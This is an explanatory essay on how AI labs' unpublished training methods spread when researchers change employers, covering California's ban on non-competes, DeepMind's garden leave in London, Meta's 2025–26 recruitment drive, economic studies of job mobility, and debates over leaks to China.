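# How AI labs' algorithmic secrets spread through job moves, and why California law rarely stops it

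## Algorithmic secrets and California's ban on non-competes

An algorithmic secret is an unpublished method or finding that lets an AI lab train a better model, or the same model with less computing power. The companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, hold many such secrets, and the researchers who know them change employers often. Most of these companies are headquartered in California, where employers can almost never forbid a departing worker to join a competitor.

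Some of these secrets are very small. One example is the data mixture, the share of each kind of text that a language model learns from. OpenAI published the whole mixture for its model GPT-3 in a 2020 paper: about 60 per cent filtered web pages, 22 per cent pages that Reddit users had linked to, 8 per cent from each of two book collections and 3 per cent Wikipedia. Finding five good numbers like these can take many costly trial runs, but a person can memorise them in a minute. Other secrets are longer, such as a recipe for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The recipe covers which tasks to use, how to score them and which settings keep the process from collapsing. Someone who has run it for a year could still write most of it on a whiteboard. A list of failed experiments,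 which lawyers call negative know-how, is also valuable because a rival can avoid spending money on ideas that don't work.

Unlike algorithmic secrets, model weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) are too large to memorize. A model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each fills two terabytes, so a thief has to copy the file, and copying can leave traces on the company's machines.

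Know-how falls between secrets and the public literature. It is the skill and judgement people gain by doing the work, and much of it is never written down. An engineer who can tell from the shape of an error curve that a training run will recover by itself has know-how. In principle she may take that skill to any employer, while the exact settings of the run belong to the company where she did the work. The two are hard to separate in practice because she learned them together.

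The labs once published much of this themselves. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in an open paper in 2017. The change since then is clearest at OpenAI, which left the model's size, hardware, computing power, data make-up and training method out of its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Other leading American labs now hold back similar details, though the Chinese company DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning method behind its R1 model in January 2025. When a lab does not publish a method, one of the main ways a rival can learn it is from the people who worked on it.

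### What an employer can use against a departing researcher

A non-compete is a contract term that bars an employee from working for a competitor for a time after leaving. A confidentiality agreement lets the employee work anywhere but forbids disclosing or using certain information. Even without a contract, a company can sue a person who takes or uses its trade secrets, which are information that is valuable because it is secret and that the company has taken reasonable steps to keep secret.

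A breach of a non-compete is easier for a lab to prove than a breach of confidence. Anyone can see where a former employee works, so a breach of a non-compete is obvious within days. To show a breach of confidence, the lab has to find out what the employee said or used at a competitor.

California bans non-competes and also limits how broad a confidentiality agreement can be. Vaquill's *California Non-Compete Section 16600 in 2026* describes *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), in which an employee had promised never to use his employer's confidential information. The contract defined that information so broadly that, he argued, he could not work in securities trading at all. The Court of Appeal held that the terms amounted to a non-compete and were void. A lab that labelled everything its researchers learned "confidential" would risk the same ruling. Trade secret law still applies, but California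 courts reject the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, under which a judge may keep someone from a new job because the work would necessarily draw on the old employer's secrets.

### Section 16600, from 1872 to the 2024 amendments

*A Tale of Two Statutes*, by Perry and Howell, dates California's ban on non-competes to 1872, long before Silicon Valley existed. The ban began in the Civil Code, and in 1941 the Legislature moved it to the Business and Professions Code, where it is now section 16600. The current text, on Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16600*, voids any contract that stops a person from doing lawful work or running a lawful business, but only "to that extent", so the restraint is void and the rest of the contract can stand.

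The exceptions to the ban concern owners. A person who sells a business, or their whole stake in one, may agree not to compete with the buyer in the area where the business traded. A departing partner in a partnership or member of a limited liability company may make a similar promise. This matters a little in AI, where large companies sometimes buy a start-up mainly to get its staff. The exception lets the buyer bind a founder who sells all her shares, but not an engineer who owned none.

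Until 2008, employers could still argue that narrow clauses were valid. Federal judges had read section 16600 as voiding only restraints that shut a person out of a profession altogether, so a ban on serving particular clients might survive. *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* ended that argument in the state's courts. Edwards was a tax manager in the accounting firm's Los Angeles office. He had agreed that for 18 months after leaving he would not do the same kind of work for any client he had served in his last 18 months there. When the firm collapsed, the bank HSBC arranged to buy part of its tax practice and offered him a job, on condition that he release Andersen from all claims. He refused to sign. According to Proskauer's *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP, 44 Cal. 4th 937 (2008)* (2008), Andersen then dismissed him and withheld his severance pay, and HSBC withdrew its offer.

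The trial court upheld the agreement as a narrow restraint, the Court of Appeal reversed, and the California Supreme Court agreed with the Court of Appeal on this point. It reasoned that if the Legislature had wanted to void only unreasonable or overbroad restraints, it could have said so. The court did not decide whether an employer may restrain a worker to protect trade secrets, because Edwards had not challenged that part of his agreement.

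Two statutes that took effect on 1 January 2024 made the ban harder to ignore. One of them, Assembly Bill 1076, wrote the *Edwards* ruling into section 16600, which now voids employment non-competes "no matter how narrowly tailored", and made it unlawful even to include such a clause in a contract. It also required employers to tell current staff, and former staff employed after 1 January 2022, individually in writing by 14 February 2024 that any such clause was void. The notices matter because workers who don't know a clause is void may well obey it. Public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation, which is trivial to an AI lab for one employee but less so for thousands.

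Senate Bill 699 added section 16600.5, which makes a void non-compete unenforceable regardless of where and when it was signed. The section also bars employers from trying to enforce one and lets workers sue for damages, an injunction and legal fees.

The ban's reach outside California is less certain than its wording suggests, because California cannot bind judges in other states. Vaquill cites *DraftKings v. Hermalyn*, in which Hermalyn, who had worked from New Jersey and New York for Massachusetts-based DraftKings, left for a competitor's Californian subsidiary. In September 2024, a federal appeals court in Boston upheld an order against him under Massachusetts law, which his contract had specified. Such rulings are a greater risk for a researcher who arrives from another state in the middle of a dispute than for one who signs a contract and works in San Francisco, where the risk is small.

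### Repayment clauses, no-poaching pacts and the failed federal rule

An employer that cannot stop workers from leaving can still make it expensive through "stay-or-pay" terms, which require a worker who leaves early to repay training costs, a bonus or some other sum. These terms have spread as lawmakers proposed bans on non-competes, according to the California Assembly's legislative analysis *AB 1697 (Kalra)* (2026). Assembly Bill 692, which the governor signed in October 2025, banned most of them in contracts made from 1 January 2026. But on 30 September 2026 the governor signed Assembly Bill 1697, which moved the start to contracts made from 1 January 2027, made the earlier version inoperative for all of 2026 and ended pending claims under it.

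The ban will not apply to large signing bonuses, the payments that matter most in AI hiring, if the employer follows certain rules. Under the new law (text published by CalMatters, 2026), a company can reclaim such a bonus from someone who chooses to leave if the repayment terms are in a separate agreement, the worker had at least five business days to consult a lawyer, and the worker could have chosen to receive the money at the end of the retention period instead. That period can last at most two years, the company can't charge interest, and the debt must shrink in proportion to the time served. Someone who took a $2 million bonus on a two-year term and left after 18 months would owe $500,000, which a well-funded competitor could cover as an ordinary hiring cost.

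Antitrust law also forbids AI labs from agreeing not to hire one another's staff when the agreement serves no wider legitimate venture. In 2010 the US Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over promises not to cold-call one another's employees. The companies settled, and in 2015 Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel agreed to pay $415 million to end a class action by the workers. Section 16600 of California's code supports the same result, since it now covers contracts that the restrained worker never signed.

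A federal attempt to ban most non-competes nationwide failed. In May 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer agency, published a rule banning nearly all new non-competes. It would also have ended most existing ones that September, though those of senior executives could stay. A federal court in Texas set the rule aside, finding that it was arbitrary and that the agency lacked the authority to make it. The agency's new leadership agreed that it lacked the authority. Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that the rule would have extinguished thirty million existing contracts and overridden the laws of all fifty states. In September 2025 the commissioners voted 3 to 1 to drop the agency's appeals, and the Federal Trade Commission's *Revision of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule* (2026) removed the non-compete rule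 from the federal regulations in February 2026.

Whether non-competes are allowed therefore still depends on the state. Washington, home of Microsoft and Amazon, allows them for workers who earn above a set salary until 30 June 2027, when a near-total ban begins. New York's governor vetoed a ban in December 2023.

### London, where a lab can make people wait

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI research lab, has its headquarters in London, where it has used non-competes that its parent company cannot use in California. In 2025 Business Insider reported that the lab was holding some departing staff to non-competes of many months. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* reports that some senior researchers faced a full year, which they spent on paid "garden leave". Strictly, a departing employee on garden leave is still paid but may not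 start work for a rival, whereas a non-compete begins once the job has ended and in Britain need not come with any pay. Accounts of DeepMind's practice use both terms, and the main difference for the researcher is whether they are paid.

The salary did not satisfy everyone. "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" one former employee asked, adding: "That's forever in AI." Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote publicly that people at the lab were contacting him in despair about how to get out of their notice periods and non-competes. Google told Business Insider that its contracts were in line with the market and that it used non-competes selectively to protect its legitimate interests, given how sensitive the work was.

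The Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) explains that a non-compete in Britain is unenforceable unless the employer can show that it is reasonable. Courts accept more than 12 months only in exceptional cases, so DeepMind's longest terms are at the limit of what a judge would normally allow. Few workers test that limit in court, because the loser generally pays the winner's legal costs. The same paper estimates that about 5 million employees in Great Britain have a non-compete, typically of around six months, and raises the concern that people obey even clauses that a court would not enforce.

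Some DeepMind staff considered moving to California for this reason. Section 16600 would largely cover a researcher who transferred to Google's offices there and then resigned. Resigning in London before moving is riskier. A Californian judge would refuse to enforce the non-compete, but an English judge might still enforce it under the English contract, as the Boston court did with a Massachusetts contract.

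British start-ups have made the same comparison, complaining that Californian rivals can hire at once while they have to wait. Сизов (2026), in *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи*, reports that Inherent Labs, founded by former DeepMind staff, published an open letter in September 2026 against non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave, signed by 20 founders. On 9 October the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation, though it is not quite clear whether he meant a full ban. Tech.eu's *UK to ban non-compete clauses, marking boon for startup and scaleups* (2026) called it a ban, while Littler's *UK Government Promises Reform of Non-Compete Clauses* described a plan to "restrict" the clauses. Finance and consulting lobbies asked for reform short of abolition, and the Budget later that month gave employers little more clarity, according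 to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*.

The choice between banning non-competes and restricting them matters a good deal for AI. In *CMA response to working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses*, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority favours a ban below a salary threshold and a time limit above it. Senior AI researchers would almost certainly earn more than the threshold, so their non-competes would be shortened rather than banned. Even a full ban might change less than the founders hope. In *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, Ward-Brennan (2026) expects firms to use garden leave more instead. Preventing this would mean limiting notice periods too, which the government's AI minister has said the government will look at.

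### The same resignation in two cities

Suppose two researchers, Maria in San Francisco and Tom in London, have the same senior job, tuning the reinforcement learning stage of a large model. On the first Monday of January, both resign to join the same competitor.

Maria's employer cuts off her access that afternoon, takes back her laptop and reminds her in writing of her confidentiality agreement. It could offer to pay her to stay at home for six months, but employment in California is generally at will, so she can decline and leave. She repays part of her signing bonus, or her new employer covers it. She has started her new job by the end of January.

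Tom's employer also cuts off his access, but it keeps him on the payroll and holds him to a twelve-month restriction. He may read published papers but may not work for the competitor, which has to decide whether to keep a place open for him until next year. He could argue in court that twelve months is unreasonable, and his employer would have to show that it is reasonable, but the case would cost money and take up part of the year he is trying not to lose.

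By the summer Maria has sat through months of planning meetings. She has not handed over her old lab's settings, which would break her agreement and might well be a trade secret violation. But she has steered her new team away from two ideas she watched fail the year before. It is hard to say, perhaps even for her, whether she was using her judgement or disclosing her old lab's secrets, and her old employer has no easy way to find out that it happened.

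Tom starts the following January. By then, other labs have rediscovered or surpassed some of what he knew, and he is a year out of practice. His old employer paid a year's salary for that delay. It now relies on the same confidentiality terms that Maria's employer has relied on since the previous January, and it has the same trouble finding out whether he follows them.

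## What moves when researchers change labs

A researcher who changes labs, as Maria did, leaves her old lab's code behind and takes what she remembers. The most valuable part may be knowing which ideas work. Labs have more ideas for improving their models than computing power to test them, and someone who has watched an idea succeed at full scale knows that it is worth the money, even if she has forgotten the settings. Negative know-how, or knowing which ideas fail, also saves money. If her new lab has ten ideas that cost $2 million each to test, and she knows that six of them fail, she can save it $12 million and some weeks of waiting by steering her colleagues away from those six.

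A researcher who changes labs also brings practical knowledge, such as how large a trial run has to be for its result to be reliable, and when to stop a run that is going wrong. She also knows whom to hire next, because she worked beside the people who solved the hard problems. An outsider can learn little about who they are from the published report on a large model, which can list hundreds of contributors.

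When a researcher changes labs, the code, the training data, the computing clusters and most of her colleagues stay behind. Losing those colleagues matters because labs divide the work finely. In reinforcement learning, one group may write the tasks, another may build the programs that score the attempts, and a third may keep thousands of chips running together. Someone from the first group can describe the scoring programs but probably can't rebuild them quickly. If one person from each group moves, the new lab gets most of the recipe and people who already know how to work together.

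Some of the best evidence on what people take with them to a new employer comes from a study of star stock analysts, *Can They Take It with Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008). When these analysts changed firms, their performance fell at once and stayed lower for at least five years. It fell most among those who moved alone or joined a weaker firm. Those who joined a stronger firm showed no significant fall. AI researchers are harder to rank than stock analysts, but they probably depend on colleagues and equipment at least as much.

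### Meta's recruitment drive

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, the latest of its openly downloadable language models, and it fell short of expectations. Critics accused the company of publishing misleading benchmark figures, and Meta repeatedly delayed the largest version. Unlike OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, Meta also had no "reasoning" model, one that works through a problem step by step before answering.

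Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set out to buy the expertise Meta lacked. After failing to acquire Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Meta paid $14.3 billion in June for 49 per cent of Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as its chief AI officer. Scale had supplied training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so Wang may have had some idea of what kinds of data Meta's rivals were buying.

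At the end of June Zuckerberg sent staff a memo, which Fortune (2025) published in full, naming eleven new researchers. Seven came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from the voice start-up Sesame. Together they had worked on almost every stage of building a model. Jack Rae had led pre-training, the first and largest stage, for Google's Gemini. Trapit Bansal had pioneered reinforcement learning on chains of thought at OpenAI, the method Meta most obviously lacked. Shengjia Zhao had led OpenAI's work on synthetic data, which is training material that models generate. Joel Pobar had worked at Anthropic on inference, which means running finished models for users.

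Zuckerberg credited at least four of the eleven with work on the same OpenAI reasoning model, o4-mini. Three of those four, Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi and Hongyu Ren, signed with Meta on the same Friday as Zhao, according to Fortune (2025). Under section 16600, OpenAI could not make employees like them wait before joining a competitor. By late July, Meta's AI unit had hired more than a dozen former OpenAI employees in two months, and Meta had named Zhao chief scientist of its new lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

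How much Meta paid is disputed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of up to $100 million and had failed to win them over. Nusca and Sternlicht (2025) pointed out in *Meta poaches OpenAI researchers for 'superintelligence' effort* that the claim of failure was at least partly wrong once the four had signed. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, disputed the bonus claim, telling staff that only a few leadership roles commanded such sums and that the offers were not simple signing bonuses. Lucas Beyer, whom Meta had hired from OpenAI's Zurich office, called the $100 million story "fake news".

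Meta was losing know-how while it paid record prices for know-how from other labs. Wired reported in August that two of Meta's recruits, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, had gone back to OpenAI after less than a month. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs, mainly in its older research group and in AI infrastructure. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist for 12 years, left in November and drew almost all of his new company's founding team from Meta's research staff.

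### Thinking Machines Lab and the moves of 2026

A team from OpenAI moved more or less intact to the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, then split up. Mira Murati founded the start-up after resigning as OpenAI's chief technology officer. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) mapped the careers of about 60 leading figures across some 40 organisations, and found that much of Murati's founding group had worked on post-training for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Post-training is the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Barret Zoph had led this work, Luke Metz had been another lead, and Sam Schoenholz had led optimisation.

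Zuckerberg reportedly offered about $1 billion for Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab. When Murati refused, Meta hired her colleagues individually. By April 2026 it had hired five founding members, according to The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab* (2026). Andrew Tulloch joined Meta in October 2025 and Joshua Gross in March 2026. Press reports put Tulloch's package at $1.5 billion over six years, though Meta had called an earlier report of an offer that large inaccurate.

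Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz returned to OpenAI in January 2026 after about 15 months away. They knew its older methods and had since seen how a competitor worked. Returning employees need little time to settle in and can compare the two labs' approaches in detail, which potentially makes them more useful than equally talented new hires.

The best-known researchers to change labs in summer 2026 went to OpenAI and Anthropic. Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, left Google for OpenAI. He had left Google once before, in 2021, and returned in 2024. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures with AI, left Google for Anthropic. Then Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, announced that she was leaving because the strain of being a founder was affecting her health. Days later, The Information reported that she was rejoining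 OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve their successors.

Weng's new field could affect how long labs keep paying this much for such moves. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that some researchers fear their bargaining power will shrink as AI does more of the work of building models, and see a narrowing window in which to use it. If they are right, departing researchers may also take less knowledge with them, because when AI agents design and run most experiments, more of what a lab learns will be in its logs and models and less in any one person's memory. But a senior researcher would still know which directions had worked, and could pass that on in a few sentences.

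### What Meta's scores can show

Meta's new lab released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. *Muse Spark* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, gave it 52 on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score. Meta's earlier Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18, and only one model each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic ranked above Muse Spark. In September, Muse Spark 1.3 reached third place with a score of 62, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026), although only Meta's partners had access to that version.

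Meta did not keep that position. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the index with harder tests, which generally lowered scores, so earlier and later results can't be compared. The best model on the new version scored 58 at launch. Two weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) reported a score of 44 for another Meta model, Muse Wonder.

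The jump from 18 to 52 is large, and its timing fits the recruits' arrival. Meta said in April that it had spent the past nine months rebuilding its methods from the ground up, so the work began in the summer of 2025. But other things changed in those months too. Muse Spark reasons before answering, which Llama 4 Maverick did not, so part of the gain came from a technique that DeepSeek had already published in outline. Meta also had far more computing power. It planned to spend $64 billion to $72 billion on capital projects in 2025, up from $28 billion in 2023, and $115 billion to $135 billion in 2026.

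One of Meta's own figures comes closer to measuring methods alone. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta said it could now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. Buying more chips would not produce that gain in efficiency. The recruits may have brought some of the improvements from OpenAI or Google. They may equally have found them in public papers or worked them out at Meta, since researchers this able would have helped even without knowledge from their old jobs. Separating these explanations would require comparing Meta with a company that had the same budget and equally good researchers who had never worked for a rival.

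### Does free movement spread knowledge?

Economists have studied the effect of non-compete laws by comparing regions and states with different rules. The classic comparison is between Silicon Valley and Route 128, the technology district around Boston. AnnaLee Saxenian's *Regional Advantage* (1994) reported that Silicon Valley added some 150,000 technology jobs between 1975 and 1990, about three times as many as Route 128, and gave much of the credit to its open, job-hopping culture. Gilson's *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999) argued that this culture had a legal cause. Massachusetts enforced non-competes and California did not, so Californian engineers could take what they knew to the next company. Gilson's historical comparison did not include a statistical test, and the two regions differed in many ways besides contract law.

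Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006), in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, used monthly US survey data on college-educated men from 1994 to 2001 to test whether workers in Silicon Valley changed employers more often. In the computer industry, living in the Valley raised the chance of changing employer in a given month by about 0.8 percentage points, or roughly 40 per cent of the average rate. Computer workers elsewhere in California changed employers about as often as those in the Valley, which suggests that the state's ban on non-competes played a part. Yet Californians in other industries changed employers no more often than people in other states, although the ban covered them too. Such a ban may therefore matter only where workers have strong reasons to move, as AI researchers do.

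Michigan provided a cleaner test because it changed its law apparently by accident. In 1985 the legislature passed an antitrust reform that also repealed the state's ban on non-competes. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patents to trace when inventors changed employers before and after the repeal, and compared Michigan with other states that did not enforce non-competes. Inventors' mobility in Michigan fell by 8.1 per cent relative to those states. It fell more among inventors who specialised in narrow technical fields, as many AI researchers do.

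These studies count job changes, so they can't show that knowledge moved with the people. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) tried to measure the benefit to the employer. It used 460 million US job records from 2010 to 2023 and identified about 1.2 million AI workers by keywords in their job titles and descriptions. It then tested whether 3,502 listed companies sold more, for given labour, capital and materials, when they hired from companies with a larger share of AI staff. Doubling that share was associated with sales about a third of one per cent higher.

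Wang and colleagues describe AI spillovers as two to three times larger than those from ordinary information technology after adjusting for the number of workers involved. Before the adjustment, the AI effect is smaller. They also conclude that the benefit comes mainly from hiring from "flat" organisations, which have few layers of management. This finding is hard to interpret because they measure flatness as employees divided by management levels and count at most twelve levels. A company with 100,000 staff and ten levels therefore scores far flatter than a start-up with 50 staff and three levels.

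Wang and colleagues used data on non-competes to test whether hiring from AI-rich firms raises a company's sales, not to measure how non-competes affect the spread of AI knowledge. A company that hires from AI-rich firms may simply be a better company, which would make hiring look more useful than it is. They therefore used an "instrument", something that shifts hiring but should not affect sales in any other way. Their instrument was how strictly non-competes were enforced in the states where each company's recruits had worked. The estimated effect of hiring on sales remained positive. But enforcement also affects wages and the hiring of other staff, so it may well influence sales in other ways.

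*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a database of 535 million employment records to trace AI workers' moves between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. The 10 per cent of companies that hired the most AI workers made 55.8 per cent of all AI hires in 2010 and 73.0 per cent in 2022. Companies that became more central to these flows went on to have somewhat higher market values, even after accounting for the size of their AI workforce.

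Li and colleagues measured moves and company value but did not measure algorithms. They acknowledge that investors might value a company more because its recruits bring useful methods, or that good prospects might attract both recruits and investors. The data leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed companies, and end before the hiring contests of 2025 and 2026.

### The case for non-competes

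Barnett and Sichelman (2020), in *The Case for Noncompetes*, argue that research of this kind does not justify a ban on non-competes. They attribute Route 128's decline to other causes, including the shift from minicomputers, in which Boston's companies had specialised, to personal computers. They also find the statistical studies too limited or mixed to support a general rule. In theory, they argue, a company that trains people and pays for risky research may invest less if it expects to lose part of the return when they leave for a competitor. On this view, a non-compete of moderate length protects that investment, and courts can strike out unreasonable ones.

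*Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) examined every change in how readily US states enforced non-competes between 1991 and 2014. An average-sized move towards stricter enforcement reduced patenting by 16 to 19 per cent over the following ten years. If non-competes encouraged research overall, patenting should have risen. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of two regions or a single repeal because it covers many more changes in the law, but it applies imperfectly to AI labs, which keep many of their best methods secret instead of patenting them. The labs' own behaviour also counts against Barnett and Sichelman's worry, since companies based in California have invested enormous sums in AI without non-competes, although they might conceivably have spent even more on research with them.

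The machine learning researcher François Fleuret has argued that staff turnover prevents any one company from becoming the single dominant AI provider. When a lab's lead depends on methods that its staff remember, competitors can gain some of that lead by hiring those staff. Hiring data give this argument some support. Li and colleagues found that a small group of US companies at the centre of AI hiring took a growing share of AI workers, but the group kept 72.6 per cent of its members from one year to the next, compared with 90.5 per cent for other kinds of work.

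Turnover protects competition less if most people move in the same direction. Anthropic was winning a "one-sided talent war" against OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to a Fortune report cited by The Next Web. A leading lab that gains more people than it loses becomes harder to catch. Small companies are especially vulnerable to losing staff. Thinking Machines Lab lost most of its founding team, mainly to Meta and OpenAI, which could offer more money and computing power. When Artificial Analysis relaunched its index in October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places.

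## Talk between labs, and how much a leaked method is worth

A researcher can pass on a method without changing jobs. Most of the big American labs have offices within about an hour of one another around San Francisco, and job moves have spread former teammates among them. For instance, former colleagues from Thinking Machines Lab now work for its larger rivals and presumably still talk to each other.

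Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known claim about such talk in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers. He said outsiders could learn those secrets at a San Francisco party or by looking through the office windows, and that a Chinese lab could offer $100 million to anyone who knew them.

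Aschenbrenner estimated that if American labs kept their algorithmic secrets, they could pull years ahead, an advantage equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much computing power. He estimated that compute efficiency, the performance a lab gets from a given amount of training computation, grows by half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, each year. At that rate, a two-year lead is equivalent to ten times the compute and a four-year lead to a hundred times. He guessed that US export controls on chips raised Chinese labs' computing costs about threefold, so on his figures, leaking one year's advances in methods would cancel out the controls.

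He forecast that the labs would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. But he also thought the labs could protect their secrets. Many people need to know the basic idea behind a breakthrough, but probably only dozens at a given lab need the implementation details, and the lab could vet those people, separate them from other staff and monitor them closely. He pointed out that trading firms such as Jane Street keep their secrets, even though people had told him they could give a competitor enough in an hour's conversation to wipe out their firm's advantage. The comparison is a little too hopeful for the labs, because many trading firms are in New York, Chicago and London, where employers can make departing staff wait before joining a competitor.

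### Did the secrets reach China?

Aschenbrenner's window closed in June 2026, and public information isn't enough to tell whether he was right. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now leads a security research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed the known thefts in April 2026 in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). In 2023 a hacker stole details of how OpenAI develops its technology from the company's internal messaging. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding of taking confidential files from Google, many of them about its AI chips. Both thefts happened before Aschenbrenner published. In spring 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to American labs. That breach happened within the window, but it involved data, and the hackers may not have been Chinese.

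These cases all involve computer systems, where copying can leave a trace that a conversation does not. Toner told the senators that an algorithmic secret is often a few sentences long, perhaps only one, and that researchers who change jobs frequently carry such secrets in their heads between companies and countries. Outsiders cannot count these transfers.

The performance of Chinese models doesn't settle the matter either. They have stayed fairly close to American ones, as Aschenbrenner expected if secrets leaked. But that could also happen if Chinese researchers were inventive, and Toner stresses that they are. A third explanation is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models, apparently to distill them. Distillation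 can transfer some of a model's abilities without revealing how its maker trained it. Toner thinks it is unclear how much of China's progress comes from distillation.

### What people hear from friends at other labs

Better evidence about ordinary talk comes from Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research and speaks to researchers at the leading labs all the time. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), he writes that the people he knows through AI safety usually tell him only what their employers would approve of, but other researchers occasionally volunteer things that seem to him like leaks of important proprietary information. He also often hears good gossip about one company from friends at another. He doesn't name any method that he learned from these conversations.

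Shlegeris also tried to estimate the value of what insiders know. He imagined choosing between a job at a leading lab, with access to its private information, and a crystal ball showing everything he would otherwise learn over the next n months. He would value the two equally if n were about 2.5. The median answer from staff he asked at AI companies was similar, but he ran no proper survey and is not very sure of the figure.

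Shlegeris was valuing information that helps make AI safe, and he thinks algorithms have historically been the least important part of that, so his estimate doesn't measure how long a training secret lasts. A rival that wanted to train a better model would value the same information differently. Shlegeris also already hears the rumours, so the gap would be wider for an outsider with no friends at the labs.

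His examples give mixed evidence. In March 2022 DeepMind published what became known as the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide a fixed training budget between a larger model and more text. They implied that labs had been building models too large and training them on too little text. According to Shlegeris, people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew this before DeepMind published it, but he doesn't say how. Somebody may have leaked it, but OpenAI researchers had published earlier scaling laws in 2020 and several of them had since moved to Anthropic, so both labs were capable of finding the result themselves.

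OpenAI's method for training reasoning models stayed secret much better. The project existed by November 2023, when its codename, Q*, reached the press. OpenAI released o1, the first model to come from it, in September 2024. Until then, outsiders knew the name and argued about what it meant. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies knew about the method. If this hearsay is true, the people guarding a secret can overestimate how far it has spread.

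He thinks OpenAI's staff also had some negative know-how long before others did, namely that scaling up reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not be enough for massive gains in capability. More generally, he knows of relatively little that was common knowledge across the leading companies but not public. That doesn't fit well with the idea that secrets spread freely at parties. Perhaps people can learn through gossip that a project exists and roughly what it does, but less easily learn the settings they would need to repeat it.

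A product launch may reveal more than gossip does. Once a lab knows that something is possible, it can justify spending heavily to work out how. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, notes that several labs released reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes using several times less training compute. DeepSeek published its R1 method four months after o1. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

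Security specialists worry more about conversation than Shlegeris's examples might suggest. For the study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), the research organisation RAND consulted 20 experts, some of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Workshop participants consistently ranked human routes, such as bribery, planted job candidates and careless talk, as the greatest threat. They said that even a transformative idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. However, only one of the 20 was an expert in AI research and one in AI safety, and most of the others worked in security. Their ratings describe what an adversary could do, not how often friends at rival labs give methods away. Similarly, researchers from different labs who share a house have plenty of opportunity to talk, but living together isn't evidence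 that they have shared methods.

### The value of a method in computing power

How much a leak matters depends on how much of a model's performance comes from methods and how much from sheer computing power. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted this equation:

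log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds of a score y is ln(y / (1 − y)). Using log-odds accounts for extra compute adding fewer points as a model nears full marks. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would lift a model from 30 per cent to about 49 per cent. The period effect measures what developers in general gained over time for the same compute. The developer effect measures how much better or worse one company's models did than those of small developers, and the remainder is specific to the individual model.

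Dividing each effect by 0.79 and raising ten to the result converts it into a multiple of compute. The effect for the last period, from July 2024 to March 2025, was 0.69, and 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5. A developer in the first period, from October 2022 to September 2023, would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute as one in the last period to get the same score.

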